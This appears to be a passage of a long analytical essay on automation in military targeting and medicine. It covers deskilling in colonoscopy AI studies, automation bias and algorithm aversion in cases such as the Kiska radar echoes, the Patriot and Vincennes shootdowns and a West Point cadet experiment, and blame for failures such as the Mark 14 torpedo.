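Official inquiries into Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 criticised training that emphasised "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues saw the same weakness when they observed training. Crews learned facts and tactics in the classroom, then learned which buttons to press in a simulator. They got little practice at the step in between, looking at a confused situation and deciding what to do.

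The report recommended teaching manual operation first and then automatic operation, so that crews have some basis for judging what the machine does. It also called for realistic scenarios, a thorough review after each exercise and enough time to develop expertise. Drills were still suitable for tasks such as setting up the equipment.

Hawley and colleagues did not measure crews' skill before and after automation, and they drew heavily on Bainbridge, so their report does not independently confirm her argument. Their account of Patriot training also suggests a different fault, that crews may never have learned to judge an air battle. If so, they had no such skill to lose, and refresher courses would not have restored it.

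### What doctors' detection rates show

Medicine has better measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The task resembles searching aerial images that software has already marked, except that a laboratory can later identify the tissue the doctor removed.

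*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, depending on the date of the examination. The study compared their unaided results in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

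| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though there were few in either period.

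Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, objected that the centres' workload had risen from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may have changed too.

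The last row of the table strengthens the objection. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance. A busier clinic or healthier patients would explain the Polish figures equally well.

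Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted for other reasons in so short a period, and the same reasoning counts against a lasting loss caused by AI. The doctors more likely searched less carefully once they were used to having help. The researchers cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less with AI switched on.

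A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' polyp detection after they had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3 per cent to 26.7 and then 27.2. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI, then fell to 36.3 without it. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

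The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary drop in attention could appear only in the Polish study. The Norwegian study also cannot rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one, because its margin of error for experienced doctors' final rate runs from roughly 23 to 31 per cent.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline. But the doctors may have improved through ordinary experience during that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The present evidence therefore supports a drop in attention better than a permanent loss of skill, and it hardly covers people who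 have worked with AI since their first day.

The change may not be all bad. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more making sure the camera covers the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when AI is missing or wrong. They want hospitals to record results with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work with it switched off. The US Navy had done much the same with its scores and imposed failures.

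### Is checking easier than doing the work?

Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it, and where it does, armed forces could accept some deskilling. Predicting a range two minutes ahead required all the gears in a rangekeeper, but anyone who could work a rangefinder could tell two minutes later whether the prediction was about right. Finding out why a prediction was wrong was harder, and with the Ford rangekeeper it took an expert.

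How much skill a check takes also depends on which mistake matters most. A doctor can decide fairly quickly whether a spot that AI has marked is a growth, but to find growths that AI has missed, he has to search the whole bowel as though he had no help. Missed growths are the main danger in colonoscopy, so a doctor who checks the machine needs nearly all his old skill.

In targeting, a wrong proposal can be worse than a missed target, and it is also easier to check for, because the analyst can examine a proposed building without searching the rest of the city. But the analyst still has to know how a school differs from a barracks when seen from above, which is the same knowledge needed to label the building unaided. There is usually no later measurement, like a rangefinder reading, to settle the question.

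Bainbridge doubted that people could check a computer's decisions in any detail. If engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, she asked, whose answer should count when the two disagree? The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Where people must follow the details, she thought the computer should use a method and pace they can follow, even if another method is more efficient. She also cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. If people check each target carefully, automated targeting may likewise save much less time than a headquarters expects.

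The other difficulty is that analysts get less practice at catching mistakes as the software improves. Suppose an analyst reviews 40 proposed targets a day. If one in 20 is wrong, he sees two mistakes a day. If one in 2,000 is wrong, he sees one every ten working weeks, and he learns from it only if somebody later tells him what the target really was.

Planting false targets in the live list would give him more practice, but one that slipped through could get people killed. Bainbridge also warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Old cases are safer, if reports from the ground have since established what each building was. If he examined ten of these a week without the software, and half were wrong, he would see 50 mistakes in the time that live work showed him one.

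## When do operators trust the machine too much or too little?

An analyst who has kept his skill still has to decide when to use it. If he rechecks every answer, the software saves him little time, and if he rechecks none, his skill makes no difference. Trust calibration means making this decision well, and people can err by trusting the software too much or too little.

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
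|---|---|---|
| The person accepts its output | Correct use | Too much trust (automation bias) |
| The person rejects its output | Too little trust (algorithm aversion) | Correct rejection |

A machine can also mislead by giving no output. A crew that relies on an alarm may overlook a danger because the alarm has not sounded. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and acting on a wrong output an error of commission.

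### Why agreement is a poor measure

A headquarters can easily count how often its staff agree with the software, but the count reveals little about their judgment. If an analyst accepts 95 of every 100 targets the software proposes, that rate alone doesn't show whether the analyst assessed them carefully.

| Correct proposals, out of 100 | Wrong ones accepted, if he chooses his five rejections perfectly | Right ones rejected, if he chooses perfectly | Wrong ones accepted, if he rejects five at random |
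|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 4 | About 1 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | About 5 |
| 70 | 25 | 0 | 28 or 29 |

Suppose an analyst approves 95 of every 100 targets a program proposes. That rate could be exactly right if the program is correct 95 times in 100. If it is correct only 70 times, the rate is reckless however skilled he is, because at least 25 wrong targets get through. Even with the better program, an analyst who rejects five proposals at random has the same approval rate as one who finds all five mistakes, and only someone who knows what the targets really were can tell them apart.

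### The Sperry repeaters

The best naval case of lost trust involves the Sperry company's data repeaters, which sent bearings and other figures around the ship. By 1920 the US Navy had Sperry fire control equipment in nineteen dreadnoughts, eleven older battleships and nine armoured cruisers. When the transmitter turned, the repeater's dial moved by the same amount in a series of small steps. The signal carried only the change in position, so the crew had to line up the transmitter and the dial before they started, and any later slip left the reading wrong until somebody lined them up again.

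Suppose the shock of a salvo, the usual cause of such slips, made a dial miss four steps of a quarter of a degree each. The dial would still follow every movement smoothly, but it would be one degree off, and a crewman watching it would see nothing wrong.

The commander of the *Pennsylvania* reported that his crew spent considerable time every day checking the alignment. In 1918 Ralph Earle, the head of the Bureau of Ordnance, described an opinion in the fleet that the instruments "may prove to be unreliable". By the end of that year the fleet had lost confidence in them.

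Most of this distrust was justified, since the repeaters failed when the guns fired, just when the crew needed them. But a repeater that was still in step looked the same as one that had fallen out of step, so a crew that stopped believing them would have thrown away good readings with the bad. Better training could not have solved this. Sperry offered a central button to realign the whole system at once, but a government engineer concluded that nobody could make the system realign itself. The navy turned to General Electric, which had built remote indicators for the locks of the Panama Canal, for self-aligning transmitters. The better machine removed the sailors' reason for doubt, so their judgment did not need correcting.

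### Firing at echoes off Kiska

In July 1943, the crews of several American warships trusted their radar too much. They were about 90 miles southwest of Kiska, a Japanese-occupied island in the Aleutians, and had reason to expect an enemy because a patrol aircraft's radar had picked up seven unidentified vessels three days earlier.

Shortly before one in the morning on 26 July, the battleship *Mississippi* reported a radar contact 15 miles away. According to Pacific Wrecks' *Battle of the Pips*, the battleship *Idaho* and the cruisers *Wichita* and *Portland* also had contacts. The cruiser *San Francisco* and all the escorting destroyers had none.

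The force opened fire at ranges of 12,000 to 20,000 yards. According to *Softening Up Kiska*, part of the navy's account of the campaign, the heavy ships of one task group alone fired 518 14-inch shells, 485 8-inch and 101 5-inch. They lit the area with star shells but never saw a target, and ships and aircraft that searched in daylight found nothing. No one fired back, but Time magazine later described lookouts reporting Japanese flares and star shells, and radar operators calling corrections for what seemed to be near misses.

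Radar officers suggested afterwards that the contacts were echoes from Amchitka, an island about 110 miles away. Radar finds a distance by timing a pulse's return, and it normally assumes that each echo comes from the latest pulse. In unusual weather a pulse can travel much further than normal and return after two more pulses have gone out. Amchitka was about 223,000 yards from the battleship *New Mexico*. If her radar left just enough time between pulses for an echo to return from 100,000 yards, the island would have appeared at

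223,000 − (2 × 100,000) = 23,000 yards

The island would also have seemed to be moving. Suppose the *New Mexico* was steaming at 15 knots across the line of sight. The bearing of an island 223,000 yards away would change very slowly. For a ship only 23,000 yards away to show the same slow change, it would have to be keeping almost level with her, at

15 × (1 − 23,000 ÷ 223,000) = 13.5 knots

This fits the radar officers' reconstruction, in which the false target was on a roughly parallel course at a slightly lower speed. The rangekeeper's comparison dials would have given little warning, because a steady course and speed would have matched the false readings closely for many minutes.

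The explanation remains a hypothesis, but it shows why contacts on four ships were weaker evidence than they seemed. Weather that could cause false contacts on one radar could cause them on several. Reports from lookouts and radar operators added little, because these men already believed an enemy was there. The lookouts may have been seeing American star shells, and the operators may have been measuring real splashes against a false target.

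Opening fire was still defensible, because shells were cheap compared with a cruiser and a real Japanese squadron would have been dangerous. Firing more than a thousand rounds without an answering shot is harder to defend. The best reason for doubt was that some ships had no radar contact. A less powerful radar might have missed a real target, but an admiral could have asked why a cruiser in the same force detected nothing.

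### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the same mistake with friendly aircraft, shooting down two and killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should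 answer automatically, got no answer, and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry found several problems. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

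The computer had already used the aircraft's missing IFF reply to classify it as a missile. The crew's own IFF check also got no reply, which seemed to confirm the symbol but added almost no new information.

A similar false agreement led to the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April. According to the official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading towards it. The operators became "increasingly confident" with each report, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. The summary did not explain what had fooled the operators, but both batteries used the same type of system, so a flight path that misled one could easily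 mislead the other.

Patriot's display made the computers' conclusions harder to doubt. MIT Technology Review describes how it presents them as icons on a screen. A missile icon does not show the crew whether the track was a close match or only just met a broad rule.

How much trust a label deserved also depended on what was in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software recognises every missile and mislabels only one flight in 1,000. It would then label 9 missiles and 41 aircraft as missiles, and the chance that a given label was right would be

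9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

In a war with the same number of flights and 900 missiles, the same software's labels would be right 96 per cent of the time. The actual rate of mislabelling in Iraq was probably lower than in this example, or crews rejected most of the bad labels. Still, the calculation supports the board's view that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

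Telling crews to be more sceptical would not have been a safe answer. Suppose a real missile would kill ten soldiers at the battery, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two airmen. Firing then leads to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in six. At 18 per cent, a crew with no way to learn more would have a slight reason to fire at something that was probably a friendly aircraft, so crews needed better evidence or a safe way to wait for it.

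The Army could have warned Patriot crews that the software was mislabelling aircraft. Hawley found that a series of tests had already revealed the problem, but the developers had not fully fixed it and the crews' training did not cover it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, complained of "absolute trust in automation". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. An officer in that position may trust the machine because he has no other way to form an opinion.

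### West Point cadets and the public

Experiments can measure how often people wrongly trust a machine, which accident inquiries can't do because they cover only cases that ended badly. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Few of the experiments involved soldiers, but if the finding holds for targeting, operators will be less likely to catch the software's remaining mistakes as it improves.

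In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public. The public group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested for the task or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. In a control condition,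 people got no advice and could not change their answer.

The main results on AI advice come from the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough to work out the right answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
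| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

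Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but accept that they cannot prove it. Differences in skill at the task are a plausible alternative. A practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. However, five rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

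The last row of the table is less reliable than it looks. Kahn and colleagues read it as evidence that people in both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the percentages are shares of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, close to the total of about 524 and 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the person had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so keeping that answer showed no aversion to algorithms. The problem affects the finding on automation bias less, because anyone who switched on wrong advice had abandoned a correct answer. The cadets abandoned fewer correct answers than the public, even though they probably started with more.

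So the experiment leaves open how common algorithm aversion is, but the error can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, a later ship than the *Vincennes* of 1945, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. They say the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft.

The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group. ChatGPT and similar programs became widely known between the two surveys. Nobody faced danger or worked with the same machine for months. The test could not detect errors of omission, because people could change their answers only after receiving advice. The study is good evidence that these cadets resisted bad advice better than young civilians did on a short, unfamiliar task, but it does not show how a tired officer would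 treat software that had been right all week.

### Displays and training that could help

One safeguard is to ask an operator for his own answer before he sees the machine's. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, so the experiment offers no comparison with people who saw the advice first. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question an output and verify it themselves. These checks take time, which a Patriot crew with one minute may not have. The observer also must not know what the machine has found, or he may see what he expects, as the lookouts off Kiska probably did.

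Displays should also make disagreement easy to see. Reports that support a target tend to accumulate on a screen, while a sensor that has detected nothing usually leaves no mark. Off Kiska, a list of the ships that had no contact would have been more useful than another report from a ship that had one. At Karbala, the screen could have shown that all the reports came from one type of radar. Displays can do this only if the sensors are connected. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships often could not share tracks or match them with one another, so a battery could be "very much alone".

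Operators also need to know when their equipment is likely to fail, and what has already failed. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired a second missile that passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another F/A-18. The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that they had just come on shift and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

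The inquiry found other evidence that the jets were friendly, so the IFF fault is only a partial excuse. But operators can't adjust their trust to account for a failure they haven't heard about. A warning beside every contact that IFF was unreliable would have reached the new watch even if the old watch forgot to mention it.

Crews can practice for these failures in training. The Defense Science Board's full report, in a passage that Hawley quotes, recommended exercises that are confusing and include "unbriefed surprises". For Patriot crews, that would mean friendly aircraft with dead transponders and missile-like flight paths. The exercises would also need tracks that look doubtful at first but turn out to be missiles, or crews would learn to hold their fire.

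Exercises help less with long, quiet watches. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but an operator can write down a reading without thinking about what it means. Shorter turns at the screen would probably help more.

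Adding a confidence figure or an explanation to each output, as many designers would, may make people rely on a machine more without making them better at judging it. The West Point experiment gives some support to this concern. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested. That was a sensible response to what they had been told. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets gained nothing by relying more on the advisers described that way.

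A confidence figure helps only if it is correct for present conditions. If engineers tested the software in the Patriot example on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, its missile labels would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. In Iraq, only 18 per cent of those labels would be right, so printing the test figure beside each icon would have badly misled operators, even though it was accurate for the test.

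Explanations can also mislead operators. Romeo and Conti warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Even an accurate explanation can do this. In the Tornado's case, the software could truthfully have reported that a fast object was descending towards the battery and had not answered an IFF signal, which would have given the crew even more reason to fire. It would have been more useful to tell them which checks nobody had made, starting with the IFF mode whose codes they had never loaded.

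## Who answers for the shot?

When a crew fires at the wrong target, the person nearest the trigger is the easiest to blame. But in naval gunnery, so many people and machines contributed to each shot that this person often decided very little.

### The decision and the key

On an American battleship in the 1940s, the captain chose the enemy ship and gave permission to open fire. A man in the plotting room closed the firing key, and a gyroscope called the stable vertical fired the guns when the deck reached the right angle.

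Suppose the ship takes 12 seconds to roll over and back, so the deck is level every six seconds. A man who closes the key at a random moment waits three seconds on average for the guns to fire. He does not choose the moment they fire, and he cannot see the target ship. He can still stop the salvo by releasing the key in time, but everything he knows about the target came by telephone or dial.

| Person or device | Part in the shot | Possible mistake |
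|---|---|---|
| Captain | Chose the target and permitted fire | Choosing the wrong ship |
| Control officer and director crew | Kept the director on that ship | Following a different ship |
| Plotting room crew | Set the target's course and speed | Predicting the wrong position |
| Man at the firing key | Closed the key when the guns were ready | Firing after an order to stop |
| Stable vertical | Completed the circuit | Firing at the wrong angle |

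Under Scott's system, the man who pressed the key chose when to fire by looking at the target. With automatic firing, the captain made the decision but operated none of the controls, and the man who pressed the key had little left to decide.

The rule in *Fire Control* made the captain alone responsible for everything that went into a shot. This gave him a strong reason to train his crew and check his equipment, and meant that somebody always had to answer for the shot. But he could be responsible for an error he had not caused. If the gyroscope failed, punishing him would not repair it. The navy needed records to learn which part of the chain had gone wrong.

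### What the records covered

Crews still used the plotting board to record a shoot long after rangekeepers had replaced it. According to Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, they noted the deflection settings, the spotter's corrections and the time of each salvo. Suppose the spotter ordered the range increased by 400 yards at 10:02, and the salvo at 10:03 fell just as short as the last. An investigator reading the record would clear the spotter and look at the men who should have applied his correction.

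Sperry sold its Battle Tracer, which plotted ships' movements on a chart, partly as a way to expose careless operators. The chart could also protect a careful operator whose officer blamed him for someone else's mistake. The operators, who had the least authority, left the most detailed evidence of their work. The chart did not record what the captain knew when he chose the target, or whether anyone had warned him.

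### The Mark 14 torpedo

The American Mark 14 torpedo (unrelated to the Mark 14 gunsight) shows what can happen when a machine's builders also keep the records of its performance. It was the newest submarine torpedo in service when the United States entered the war in December 1941, and captains soon reported that well-aimed shots were missing. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes that the submarine *Sargo* fired twelve torpedoes at four targets that month without a hit.

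The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, at first blamed the captains. The navy removed several from command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Cox accepts that some deserved it, but they had also been firing torpedoes that did not work.

The Bureau trusted its test results. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's wartime history, explains that every torpedo came with a log of its trial runs. A recorder inside the torpedo measured depth by water pressure, but the pressure at the instrument's inlet differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. The depth control had the same error, so the two instruments agreed while the torpedo ran too deep. Firing through nets sometimes showed a different depth, but the testers believed the recorder.

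They had also missed a plain warning. In 1938 half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed to work properly, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their noses. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Southwest Pacific, ran his own test in Australia. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set to run ten feet deep at a net 850 yards away, and the torpedo cut the net at 25 feet. Several more gave similar results. The Bureau rejected the test over how the torpedoes were balanced. After further net firings, it told the fleet on 1 August that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep. By then Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes.

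Correcting the depth exposed two more faults.

| Fault | Why earlier tests missed it | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ran about ten feet too deep | The recorder had the same error as the depth control, and practice heads were lighter than warheads | Net firings in summer 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder went off too early | The only live test of the exploder against a ship took place in 1926 | Captains' reports and intercepted Japanese messages, by mid-1943 |
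| Contact exploder failed on square hits | Tests had not kept up with faster torpedoes | Firings at a cliff and drops onto steel plates, August 1943 |

The magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the torpedo under a ship when it sensed the ship's magnetic field. In early 1942 the Bureau advised captains to set their torpedoes to pass ten feet under the keel. Because of the depth error, they passed about 20 feet under, which was often too far for the exploder to work. Once they ran at the right depth, some exploded up to 50 feet short of the target, which could look like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes went off early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 per cent.

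In the summer of 1943, the commander of the Pacific Fleet ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. Cox dates the order to 24 June, while the Bureau's history gives 24 July. Torpedoes now had to strike the ship, and many that did failed to explode. The firing pin moved across the torpedo instead of along it, so a hard, square hit could jam the pin. On 24 July the *Tinosa* fired at a huge Japanese tanker in almost perfect conditions, and Zimmerman (2013) reports eleven duds.

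A submarine command's report from about the same time listed only nine failures of the contact exploder and more than 600 hits. If the report was right, about 1.5 per cent of the torpedoes that struck a ship were duds, and eleven duds in a row would have been practically impossible. Lockwood had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff and others dropped onto steel plates, while the Bureau fired some at armour plates. Both concluded that the pin was at fault. With a lighter pin and a stronger spring, the torpedo was reliable by January 1944.

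The Bureau had some reason to suspect that the captains were at fault. With the same equipment in the same waters, some claimed hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 per cent. The gap was good evidence that skill mattered, but not that the torpedo was sound, because a fault in every torpedo would lower every captain's score.

The dispute also made the captains' reports less reliable. Cox writes that some secretly switched off the magnetic exploder after the navy refused permission. They then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired so many torpedoes at each one. People who expect blame have a reason to hide information that engineers need.

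In 1943 the head of the Bureau, Admiral William Blandy, wrote to the torpedo station at Newport that the lack of proper testing discredited both organisations. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the navy had tested it in conditions as close to battle as possible. The rule was good but came too late for the captains who had already lost their commands.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked aircraft and controlled missiles. The computers recorded their data on tape, so the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), could compare the system's information with the crew's reports.

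The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight lasted seven minutes, and for most of that time the ship's crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

| Information | On the ship's tapes | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with 7,800 feet in the report afterwards |
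| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | An ordinary code that any aircraft could send | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Away from the centre line and apparently moving to attack |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his console, but the equipment that requested identification signals did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment kept sending requests to the area around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, which made such a reply possible.

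The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Medical officers suggested that under stress the men had fitted the information to the attack they expected. One operator may also have read out the falling range, and others may have mistaken it for altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea.

Aegis had also changed the number it used to identify the airliner. About two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator called up the old number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That was close to the speed the ship later reported for the airliner. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the inquiry ruled out one kind of confusion between tracks.

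Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify a type of aircraft. It had the right altitude and signal code, but people had to decide what they meant. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they say the crew rejected the ship's correct identification.

Captain Will Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable data link, so he could not check Rogers's report. When an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. He held his fire at 20 miles, but the aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings and kept coming. At about ten miles, a missile supervisor confirmed the order to engage and pressed a button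 authorising fire, and Rogers turned the firing key.

Unlike the captain of a battleship, the man who decided to fire had also turned the key, but this gave him no better evidence. He was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports from his air warfare coordinator, who relied on more junior men. The coordinator could have looked at the console in front of him and seen that the airliner was climbing.

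The nearby frigate *Sides* also tracked the aircraft. Her captain decided it was not a threat, partly because of its course and because it emitted no radar signals. His judgment shows that it was possible to look at the available evidence and not see an attacker. But his decision was easier, since the aircraft was not flying straight at his ship.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American and recommended no punishment. He held that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a gunfight, while Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility. General George Crist, the regional commander, sent the air warfare coordinator a letter of censure for failing to check the reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the coordinator as Commander Lustig. Crowe objected to the letter, and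 the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

Fogarty was much less critical of the equipment. He called its performance excellent and thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time summed up the leaked findings in the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Yet Fogarty also recommended that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, which could not display it in real time, and find a way to make the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. Aegis may have worked as designed, but the design made both of the crew's main errors easier to commit.

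Later critics examined events before the last seven minutes. In 1992 the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles reported in Newsweek that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters and accused the Pentagon of a cover-up. In their warnings, the crew had described the ship as being in international waters. If the ship had crossed into Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, that decision deserves more of the blame than a misread console.

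Investigators could use the tapes to reconstruct every button operators pressed at the command and decision consoles. But the part of Aegis that ran the displays for Rogers and two of his senior officers left no usable data, so the inquiry had to depend on what they remembered doing. Any future system that logs how an analyst handled a target should also log what the commander saw and how long he looked at it.

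### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a common way of assigning fault in which a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and of the people behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators relied on another reading that wrongly suggested there was too much. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but early news coverage focused on human error. The presidential commission also described wider problems, but wrote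 that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The law can also put the blame on the human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American regulations make pilots responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

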